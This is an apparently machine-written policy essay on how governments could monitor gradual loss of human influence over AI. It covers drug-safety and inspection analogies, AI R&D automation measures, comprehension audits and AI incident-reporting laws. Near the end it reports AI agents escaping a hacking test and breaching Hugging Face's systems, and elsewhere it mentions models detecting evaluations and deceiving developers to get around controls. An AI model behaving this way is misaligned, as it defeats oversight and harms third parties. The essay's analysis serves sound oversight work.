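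Because the agency chose firms to inspect at random, the difference probably reflects the inspections and not some feature of firms that attract inspectors. The sample included only single-site firms, so the result may not hold for large companies. The study also compared random inspection with no random inspection, not with a better complaint system, so it shows that patrols can help but not that they help more than alarms would.

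### Vioxx and the problem of a common illness

Workers can check their payslips to see whether they were underpaid, but patients who took Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had no comparable way to know whether it had harmed them. More than 80 million people used the drug between May 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

Suppose 1,000 people in their seventies take a painkiller for a year. Twenty would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises the number to 30. Heart attacks are not unusual at that age, and the doctors can't tell which patients are the extra ten. If they report one case in ten as a possible side effect, the regulator receives three reports and still doesn't know whether the usual number of heart attacks in such a group is 20 or 30.

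Drug regulators have long relied on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which are a kind of fire alarm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious side effects go unreported. It adds that such systems are especially weak when the harm is delayed or the illness is already common. A drug that caused a very rare illness would be easier to catch, because even a few reports would look unusual.

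Doctors reported heart problems among Vioxx patients. According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical off-targets*, heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the reports on the drug from 1999 onward. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared two reports on these notifications in February 2001. The FDA required Merck to add precautions to the label but did not order the further safety trials that scientists were urging. The doctors' reports could not show whether patients were having more heart attacks than they would have had without the drug.

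Better data also took time to settle the matter. In June 2000 the FDA received results from a trial in which 0.5 percent of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, recall that the initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx left the market only after a 2004 trial compared it with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel.

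Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon a regulator could have found the harm by searching medical records. They used records from British general practitioners and identified 3,218 people who had taken Vioxx and then had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. They made two comparisons:

- **With other patients.** The researchers matched these people with 10,745 other Vioxx users of the same age and sex at the same medical practice. Current users had an 18 percent higher rate of heart attack, stroke or heart failure than people who had stopped taking the drug. The difference became statistically clear after three years of sales.
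- **With the same patients earlier.** The drug was in use in 42 percent of the three-month periods just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, but in only 29 percent of earlier periods in the same patients' lives. This implied an 83 percent higher rate, and the signal was clear after two years.

A routine search could therefore have revealed the link in 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that Danish researchers found their country's records could have revealed the link after 18 months. Patadia and colleagues searched seven European databases without specifying the suspected harm beforehand, and detected the signal four years earlier than voluntary reports did.

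These studies have the benefit of hindsight. Someone who already knows which drug and illness to examine avoids the false leads that a regulator would meet when screening thousands of combinations. The search by Patadia and colleagues partly answers this objection. The two-year result is also less reliable because it compares patients with their own pasts, which exaggerates the risk when use of a drug is growing, as it usually is just after launch.

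Researchers can also look for such a harm without following individual patients. *The Tell-Tale Heart* compared hospital stays for heart attacks with prescriptions of Vioxx and a similar drug, celecoxib. Stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 percent while Vioxx was on sale and closely followed the number of prescriptions, but stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of patients, because two trends can move together by coincidence.

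The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 to look for such harms itself. After a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, the full system was in place by February 2016. It can analyze information on more than 300 million people, according to *Integrating Real-World Evidence in the Regulatory Decision-Making Process*. This patrol has relied mainly on health insurance claims.

Finding a pattern in these records is easier than proving its cause. Doctors do not prescribe at random, so people who take a drug may already be sicker than those who don't. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* describes such bias as a continuing difficulty for Sentinel. Insurance claims also leave out many clinical details. This kind of patrol is therefore most useful for helping a regulator decide what to investigate next.

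### When more inspections achieve little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which inspecting factories more often had disappointing results. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial. Working with the researchers, the pollution regulator doubled its rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of these plants. It had to assign the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it thought best.

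Inspectors cited these plants for pollution violations more than twice as often as the others, according to an earlier version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues. Yet the plants improved their compliance only slightly. The regulator mostly reserves costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the random visits were less likely to reach them. The extra visits found violations that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, but most of these had few consequences for the plant.

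When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations using a statistical model of the regulator and the plants, so it depends on that model, unlike the experimental result.

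Random inspections are still useful for learning how common a problem is. If 50 of 1,000 factories are extreme polluters, 100 random visits will find about five, which gives an estimate of 5 percent for the whole state. An experienced inspector choosing which factories to visit might find 25 in 100 visits, but could not tell from them how many remain. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the regulator knew too little about which plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

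Some agencies use data to choose which sites to inspect. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program has selected workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. But targeting gives officials more discretion, which they can abuse to spare their friends. Another Gujarat experiment, on who pays a factory's auditors, dealt with a related threat to honest inspection.

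### What carries over to AI

Of these examples, Vioxx is the closest to gradual loss of control. The harm was spread over many people, each case had an innocent explanation, and comparing records revealed a pattern that nobody could see in a single case. Similarly, someone who compared hundreds of cities like the imaginary one over several years might see that caseworkers everywhere had stopped checking their AI systems.

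That comparison would need records of where institutions use AI and of what happens to human influence there. The Vioxx researchers had prescriptions and diagnoses, which doctors had recorded for other reasons. They could also compare patients taking the drug with people who had stopped, or with the same patients in earlier months. If most cities adopt AI at about the same time, a monitor will have few unaffected cities to compare them with and will depend on records from before the change.

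The evidence on deterrence applies less well to gradual loss of control. Village officials stole less because they expected auditors to expose them, and employers seem to take more care when they expect a complaint or an inspection. A council that slowly stops amending its AI-drafted budget has broken no rule, so the prospect of an inspection gives it little reason to change. Much of the value of patrols would therefore have to come from what they find.

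A rule requiring human review would give inspectors something to enforce, but organizations might adapt to the inspection, as the Javanese officials seem to have done. If inspectors checked only that a person had signed each decision, a city could supply the signatures without anyone reading the files.

Targeting would also be hard at first. Gujarat's regulator had some idea which factories were dirty, but a new monitor of AI would have no comparable history. It might do better to start with a random sample, to learn how common the problem is, and choose its targets later. Random visits had disappointing results in Gujarat, but they were used there to enforce a known standard, so those results are a weaker objection to using random visits to find out what is happening.

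The greatest difficulty in applying these findings to AI is that the inspectors and researchers knew what they were looking for. The law set a minimum wage and a limit on pollution, and a heart attack is a recognizable event. But there is no agreed level of human influence below which a city has lost control. An inspector who learned that caseworkers overrule one recommendation in 500 could not tell from that number whether the caseworkers had stopped checking or the system had become very good.

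Olken faced a smaller version of this problem, since missing sand could have been stolen or blown away. He could solve it by building roads where he knew nothing had been stolen and measuring those. A monitor of human influence would need a similar check, such as adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the caseworkers' files and counting how many they catch.

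## Indicators of human influence and of delegation to AI

The third premise of the argument for patrols is that at least one indicator changes when human influence or delegation to AI changes. Statistical offices and AI companies already count some delegation, and one of those counts has risen very fast. Human influence is harder to measure because it doesn't depend only on how much is delegated. An institution can hand over most of its decisions to AI and still do what people want, or hand over none and ignore them.

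### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems they discuss, but warn that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well such a system serves people. The table lists their main proposals and official surveys of business AI use.

| Indicator | What an overseer would count | Who holds the data | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
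| **Labor's share of income** | Pay and benefits as a share of national income | Statistical offices | Long official series |
| **AI's share of output** | Output due to AI, separate from labor and capital | AI companies and their customers, in pieces | A proposal |
| **Business use of AI** | Firms that say they use it | Statistical offices | Regular surveys |
| **Corporate decisions** | Major decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | The firms | A proposal |
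| **Human-made culture** | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly created | Platforms and publishers | A proposal |
| **AI relationships** | How many people have them, and how deep they are | Chatbot companies | Some company studies of conversations |
| **Complexity of laws** | Length and difficulty of legislation | Anyone, since laws are public | Texts to analyze |
| **AI in government** | Its role in courts, policymaking and security services | The agencies | Partial public lists |
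| **Democratic influence** | How far votes and other democratic means change outcomes | Researchers, from polls and public records | Academic studies |

Labor's share of income is the indicator with the longest record. If an economy produces $100 of output and $60 goes to workers as pay and benefits, the share is 60 percent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would drift toward zero if AI took over most work, perhaps during a boom that hid the change. But the share also falls when rents or profits rise for other reasons, and it depends on how much of self-employed people's income statisticians count as pay. A steady share also wouldn't prove that people still had influence, because a firm could keep paying managers who sign whatever its software decides.

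There is no obvious way to calculate AI's share of output. Suppose a law firm bills a client $20,000 for a contract and pays $1,000 for the AI used to draft it. National accounts would treat the $1,000 as a purchase and divide the other $19,000 between pay and profit. None of these figures measures how much of the drafting the AI did.

Official surveys of business AI use are simpler. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, also runs a regular survey. These surveys cover firms of every kind, including those that use no AI, while an AI company's records cover only its own customers. But a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a firm relies on AI. A bakery that had a chatbot write one advertisement and an insurer that lets AI settle every claim both count as users. Asking the insurer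 how many of its last 100 claims a person decided would be more informative.

AI companies can see in more detail what people delegate. In a 2025 report on its users, Anthropic estimated that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India. Three-quarters of the companies working with Claude used it to do entire pieces of work, according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). Anthropic (2026) describes this research as ongoing and covering both consumers and businesses. However, a company sees only the requests made to its own product, not what people do with the results, so it cannot tell whether a customer who asked for a complete report rewrote all of it or sent it out unread.

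The political measures are the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. But legislatures wrote unreadable statutes long before AI, and a citizen can now ask a chatbot to explain one. Whether votes still change outcomes is a much better measure because it is close to the definition of human influence, but it is much harder to determine. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where those with power in one system use it to gain power in another.

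A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects some of these indicators, covering AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

### AI's share of AI research

The most detailed proposals concern the companies that build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D) and how this affects human oversight. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap if AI produces more code than people can check, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and may free researchers to spend more time checking.

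| Measure | What a company would count | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. **Research tests** | AI scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| 2. **Human comparisons** | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. **Oversight tests** | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. **Misalignment tests** | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | High | Low to moderate |
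| 5. **Computing efficiency** | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. **Staff views** | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | High | Low |
| 7. **High-stakes decisions** | AI's part in decisions such as whether to release a model | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. **Researchers' time** | Hours spent on research and on checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
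| 9. **Defects** | Faults in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. **Subversion** | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. **Headcount** | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. **Computing use** | Computing power used for each activity | Moderate to high | High |
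| 13. **Capital share** | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. **Permissions** | Actions AI may take, and the approval each requires | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves. By these ratings, the measures that bear most directly on whether people are in charge, such as AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the defects that slip past review, are among the hardest to collect and the ones companies least want to share. Measures that are easy to obtain tend to be ambiguous. For example, a company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other research costs has a capital share of 80 percent. If it doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 89 percent, but it may simply have trained a bigger model with the same researchers doing the same jobs.

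Outsiders can estimate a few of these figures, such as headcount and total computing, from public sources, but they depend on the companies for most of the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests of AI models cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry.

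The most prominent voluntary release is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

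*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). No category scored 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

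The result depends on how Anthropic divides work into tasks and on an AI model's judgment of its own product. It also omits an important factor, which is whether people understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person does not have to understand the work to approve it.

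Anthropic's oversight figures have the same limitation. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of their dangerous actions.

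Outside evaluators can only partly help with this. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speedup to AI itself. METR could check Anthropic's figures, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

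### Two offices that delegate 80 percent of their decisions

Every measure of delegation is hard to interpret because heavy AI use may strengthen people or weaken them. The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense. They may be getting more of what they want done. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

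An invented example shows what a patrol would need to look for. Two county offices issue building permits. In each, AI decides 80 percent of the applications and staff decide the rest. An officer signs each AI decision before it goes out.

At the Harbor County office, officers read the files. They know which rules the system applies, they can change its decisions, and twice a year they switch it off and work by hand for a day. At the Lake County office, the officers who could assess a drainage plan have retired, and only the vendor knows how the system is set up. Officers there sign the files without reading them, and reverse a decision mainly when an applicant's lawyer calls.

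| Measure | Harbor County | Lake County |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that AI decides | 80% | 80% |
| AI decisions with an officer's signature | 100% | 100% |
| Average wait for a permit | 3 days | 3 days |
| AI decisions that officers reverse | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors that officers catch | 42 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Recent changes to the system that officers can explain | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Attempted reversals that take effect within a week | 48 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
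| Time to resume work by hand in a shutdown drill | 1 day | More than 2 weeks |
| Time before a new rule from the county board affects decisions | 2 weeks | 5 months |

The first four rows, which are identical, show what an office would probably report if asked how much it used AI and whether people were reviewing the results. The differences appear only when an overseer tests how people respond by planting an error, asking for an explanation, switching the software off or changing a rule.

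Interviews and self-reports, which the essay suggests, would be easier, but Lake County's officers may be happy with the system even if they have lost influence over it. Users in the *Who's in Charge?* study similarly gave above-average ratings to conversations that might have led them astray. A better test would be to have officers predict the system's decisions on new applications, since the essay also treats an inability to predict a system as a sign of lost power. This test could still miss a loss of influence, because officers could predict very accurately that the system will refuse every application from one part of the county, yet be unable to change those decisions.

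According to one reply to the essay, tests with planted errors concentrate on failures the tester expects. They miss organizations whose staff find a problem but respond too slowly, or do nothing because they worry about liability. The table therefore also includes a count of how many attempted reversals take effect. An officer who spots a wrong refusal but has to wait four months for the vendor to correct it has not controlled the decision.

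Only the last row concerns the county's residents. Officers could understand their AI system thoroughly and still ignore residents, in which case people would be in charge of the AI but residents would have little influence over the office. To find out whether residents have influence, an overseer has to start from something residents decided, such as a board vote to allow garden sheds without a permit, and check whether the office's decisions changed.

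### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a "comprehension audit", which they designed for AI companies. An auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains a model, and studies the code and records without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them in at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

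The auditors question the researchers as in the oral defense of a thesis. The researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results were. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze anything or compose their answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know. The auditors try to grade what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

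A team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. If it fails, the company pauses development of that work and any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release models, and the company withdraws the affected releases.

The case for such audits rests partly on evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and did not work significantly faster on average. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

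Their own data come from open-source AI projects, where anyone can see the code and the reviewers' comments. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the period up to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level where the researchers detected AI use, and to 46 percent where they did not. Yet for contributions with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 percent. For that group, an overseer who checked only whether a review had taken place would have missed the drop in attention.

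Reviewers may have written fewer comments for reasons other than understanding less. Code may have become cleaner, or reviewers may have asked an AI their questions instead of writing them down. Companies may also review code differently from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive and treat comment counts as a guide to where auditors should look.

Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need refining through use. They see value in extending the audits to other organizations that use AI to write software. A permit office goes beyond that suggestion, but the method would be easy to apply there. An auditor could choose ten recent changes to Lake County's system and ask the officers what each one did and who had asked for it. The officers would need to know much less than a researcher at an AI company,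 and an auditor could probably learn enough to question them in a few weeks.

### How many checks a patrol needs

An overseer responsible for hundreds of offices can't examine every decision, so sample size matters. If a practice occurs in a share *p* of cases and an inspector checks *n* cases at random, the chance of missing the practice entirely is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If one decision in 1,000 goes out after an officer has tried and failed to stop it, an inspector who checks 1,000 random decisions still has a 37 percent chance of finding no such case. Checking about 3,000 reduces that chance to 5 percent. Dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence of finding at least one case. This assumes that the inspector recognizes every such case. If inspectors recognize only four in five, they need about 3,750 checks.

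Random audits need far fewer checks to find common failures than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's research contributions would fail a comprehension audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, it takes 90. Audits are therefore suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is the main aim of Bodkin and colleagues. Audits would be a poor way to find a practice that occurs once in 1,000 cases, since 3,000 meetings of 90 minutes each would take 4,500 hours, excluding preparation. For rare problems, an inspector would do better to search logs or follow up warning signs.

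It takes more checks to show that something is getting worse. Say that officers sign 20 percent of AI decisions without reading them, and a year later the figure is 22 percent. The number of decisions to check in each year is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78] ÷ (0.22 − 0.20)² ≈ 6,500

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if nothing has really changed. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Since each survey round needs its own sample, the comparison takes about 13,000 checks in total.

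Because of the last term, detecting small changes takes many checks. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent takes only about 290 checks per round, because ten points is five times two points and the required sample shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. If unread decisions rise by two points a year, an overseer who can make only a few hundred checks per round could therefore wait five years and compare the first survey with the latest one. Small patrols can detect a slow decline this way, but they detect it late, which was also the complaint about fire alarms.

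These numbers assume that each decision is independent, but decisions from one office tend to be similar because the same manager tells everyone whether to read the files. Suppose that an inspector checks 65 decisions from each of 100 offices, and that the correlation between decisions in the same office is 0.05. The 6,500 checks then give about as much information as 1,550 independent ones. Visiting more offices and checking fewer decisions in each would give more information for the same number of checks, but would require more travel.

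A random sample also needs a complete list to draw from. If officers paste applications into a chatbot on their own phones, their decisions on them will look entirely human in the office's records. Bodkin and colleagues see a similar gap at AI companies, where AI use on a researcher's own machine may leave no trace in the shared records unless the researcher reports it or the company monitors the machine.

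### Late warnings and missing thresholds

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures are lagging, meaning that they record automation only after it has happened. By the time the figures look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene. An annual survey could miss a large change. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research in February 2026 and 26 percent within six months. A survey held every February would have recorded the first figure and produced no other until 2027.

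Some measures could also move in the wrong direction. As AI makes researchers more productive, a company may hire more of them, so headcount could rise until shortly before AI can do the whole job. AI might also take over every task except choosing what to work on. Chan and colleagues point out that automating this last task could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measured share of automated work.

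Tests of what AI models can do give earlier warning, because a company can't delegate a task to AI until AI can do it. But they are an imprecise guide to what companies will delegate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would agree not to pass a set level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture what models gain from the later stage of training, in which they learn to write code and solve science problems.

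Even with a timely, accurate measure, someone has to decide what level is too high. Kulveit and colleagues leave this question open, and Bodkin and colleagues criticize measures of research automation for lacking such a threshold. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent doubted that the question has a good answer: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it.

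Companies have set some thresholds anyway. Anthropic's is the point where AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Outsiders may still disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

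A threshold also needs a consequence for crossing it. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a limit on each. A company that exceeded a limit would have incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as developing new applications. The comprehension audit sets no numerical limit, so a company could automate as much as it liked provided that somebody responsible could explain the result. Auditors would then have the difficult task of judging what counts as an adequate explanation.

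Governments could start with a less ambitious threshold that only triggers an inspection. If Lake County's officers caught 30 of 50 planted errors one year and 15 the next, an overseer could justify sending an inspector without a theory of human influence. An inspection should require less evidence than an order to stop a company's research, because a false alarm would waste a few days of the inspector's time, whereas a wrongful order could cost the company a fortune.

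### When the measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose that Lake County's board hears about the unread files and orders officers to reverse 5 percent of the AI's decisions. Officers could comply by reversing some harmless ones, perhaps approving a few sheds that the system had refused, without anyone understanding the system better.

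People could game the other measures too. Officers might learn to recognize planted files because the applicants have no earlier records. A company that fears regulation could understate how much of its work it has automated, as Chan and colleagues note. The software may also distort a test, because the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, according to Chan and colleagues.

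Gaming is a particularly serious problem because the theory of gradual loss of control predicts it, as in Christiano's story of the city with misleading crime figures, so anyone convinced by the theory has a reason to distrust the indicators. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value people give up by restricting AI, the harder they will try to get around the restrictions. If they are right, the incentive to game indicators of human influence will be strongest when delegation is most profitable, and organizations will have capable AI to help them meet the targets. AI would probably also do much of the measuring, as it did when Claude graded Claude's share of Anthropic's research.

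One reply is to use several measures with different weaknesses. If Lake County's officers reverse decisions at random to meet their quota, they will reverse many correct ones, and an inspector who rereads a sample of the reversals will notice. Chan and colleagues would be particularly worried if AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the defects found in AI's work rose at the same time. But this protection is weak if a single company supplies all the figures, and stronger if some come from outside, for example from surveys that an independent organization runs with the company's staff.

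Bodkin and colleagues also propose bringing in new auditors from time to time, choosing some of the work at random and leaving too little time before the meeting for anyone to cram. Officers can't prepare answers about just ten of the year's 200 system changes if they don't know which ones an auditor will ask about. Their easiest way to pass may be to keep up with the changes, which is what the audit is for. This is an advantage over counting signatures, because officers can score well on that measure simply by signing.

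The third reply is to attach no rewards or punishments to the scores. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers to discipline researchers for a failed audit or mention it in their performance reviews. But in their design, a failed audit can also delay a release worth a great deal of money, so the company would still have a strong reason to want a pass. This conflict is hard to avoid, because any threshold that triggers a burdensome response gives people a reason not to cross it.

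Governments could reduce this conflict by running two separate programs. In the first, inspectors would check a random sample only to produce statistics and would keep each organization's results confidential. In the second, auditors with enforcement powers would choose their own targets. The US Census Bureau's business surveys already resemble the first program, because the law prevents other agencies from using a firm's confidential answers to regulate it. The drawback is that a statistical inspector who discovered that Lake County's officers could no longer switch off their own system would have to add the case to the national total without telling anyone which county it was.

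## Duties to report AI incidents and AI use

Companies and public offices hold most of the records that a patrol would need. The fourth premise of the argument for patrols is that governments can get this information and act on it. Whether they can get it depends largely on what the law requires organizations to report.

An incident report notifies an authority that a specified harmful or dangerous event has happened. It works like a fire alarm, except that the company must report itself. A usage report is a regular account of how much AI an organization uses, for what, and with what human review, which the organization must file whether or not anything went wrong. Usage reports would allow police-patrol monitoring, because an overseer could compare one quarter with the next without waiting for an incident.

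Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require incident reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law is based on trusting AI companies, which have much of the expertise, to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and then having public bodies check their claims.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

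- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

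Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely, and a comparison by the consulting firm KPMG gives one definition of an incident for all three states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is stricter about timing. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and must report even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

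An Illinois law signed in July 2026 comes closer to police-patrol monitoring. It makes AI companies hire independent auditors to check their safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the law's deadline and maximum penalty.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", to report "serious incidents". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

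| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | The same, or reasonable belief in one | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
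| **Authority in charge** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office of the European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature originally allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but a later amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU figures come from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

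In Lupia and McCubbins's model of alarms, the deterrent to lying is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the same reasoning applies to a company that says nothing. For a company with $20 billion of annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California, or about 26 minutes of revenue, and $600 million in the EU, or about 11 days. If the company hides an incident and has a one in ten chance of exposure, its expected penalty is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Bad publicity may matter more to it than either. In California, only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

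The public learns little directly from California's reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor a yearly summary without names. The public can read more about companies' plans, since all three states require large developers to publish their safety protocols. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

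### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

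OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research or through disclosures by AI companies, hacked firms and government evaluators. The public's reliance on these sources is not quite proof that compulsory reporting failed, since a confidential report would not have informed the public. But California's officials said that the breach did not meet the threshold for even a confidential report.

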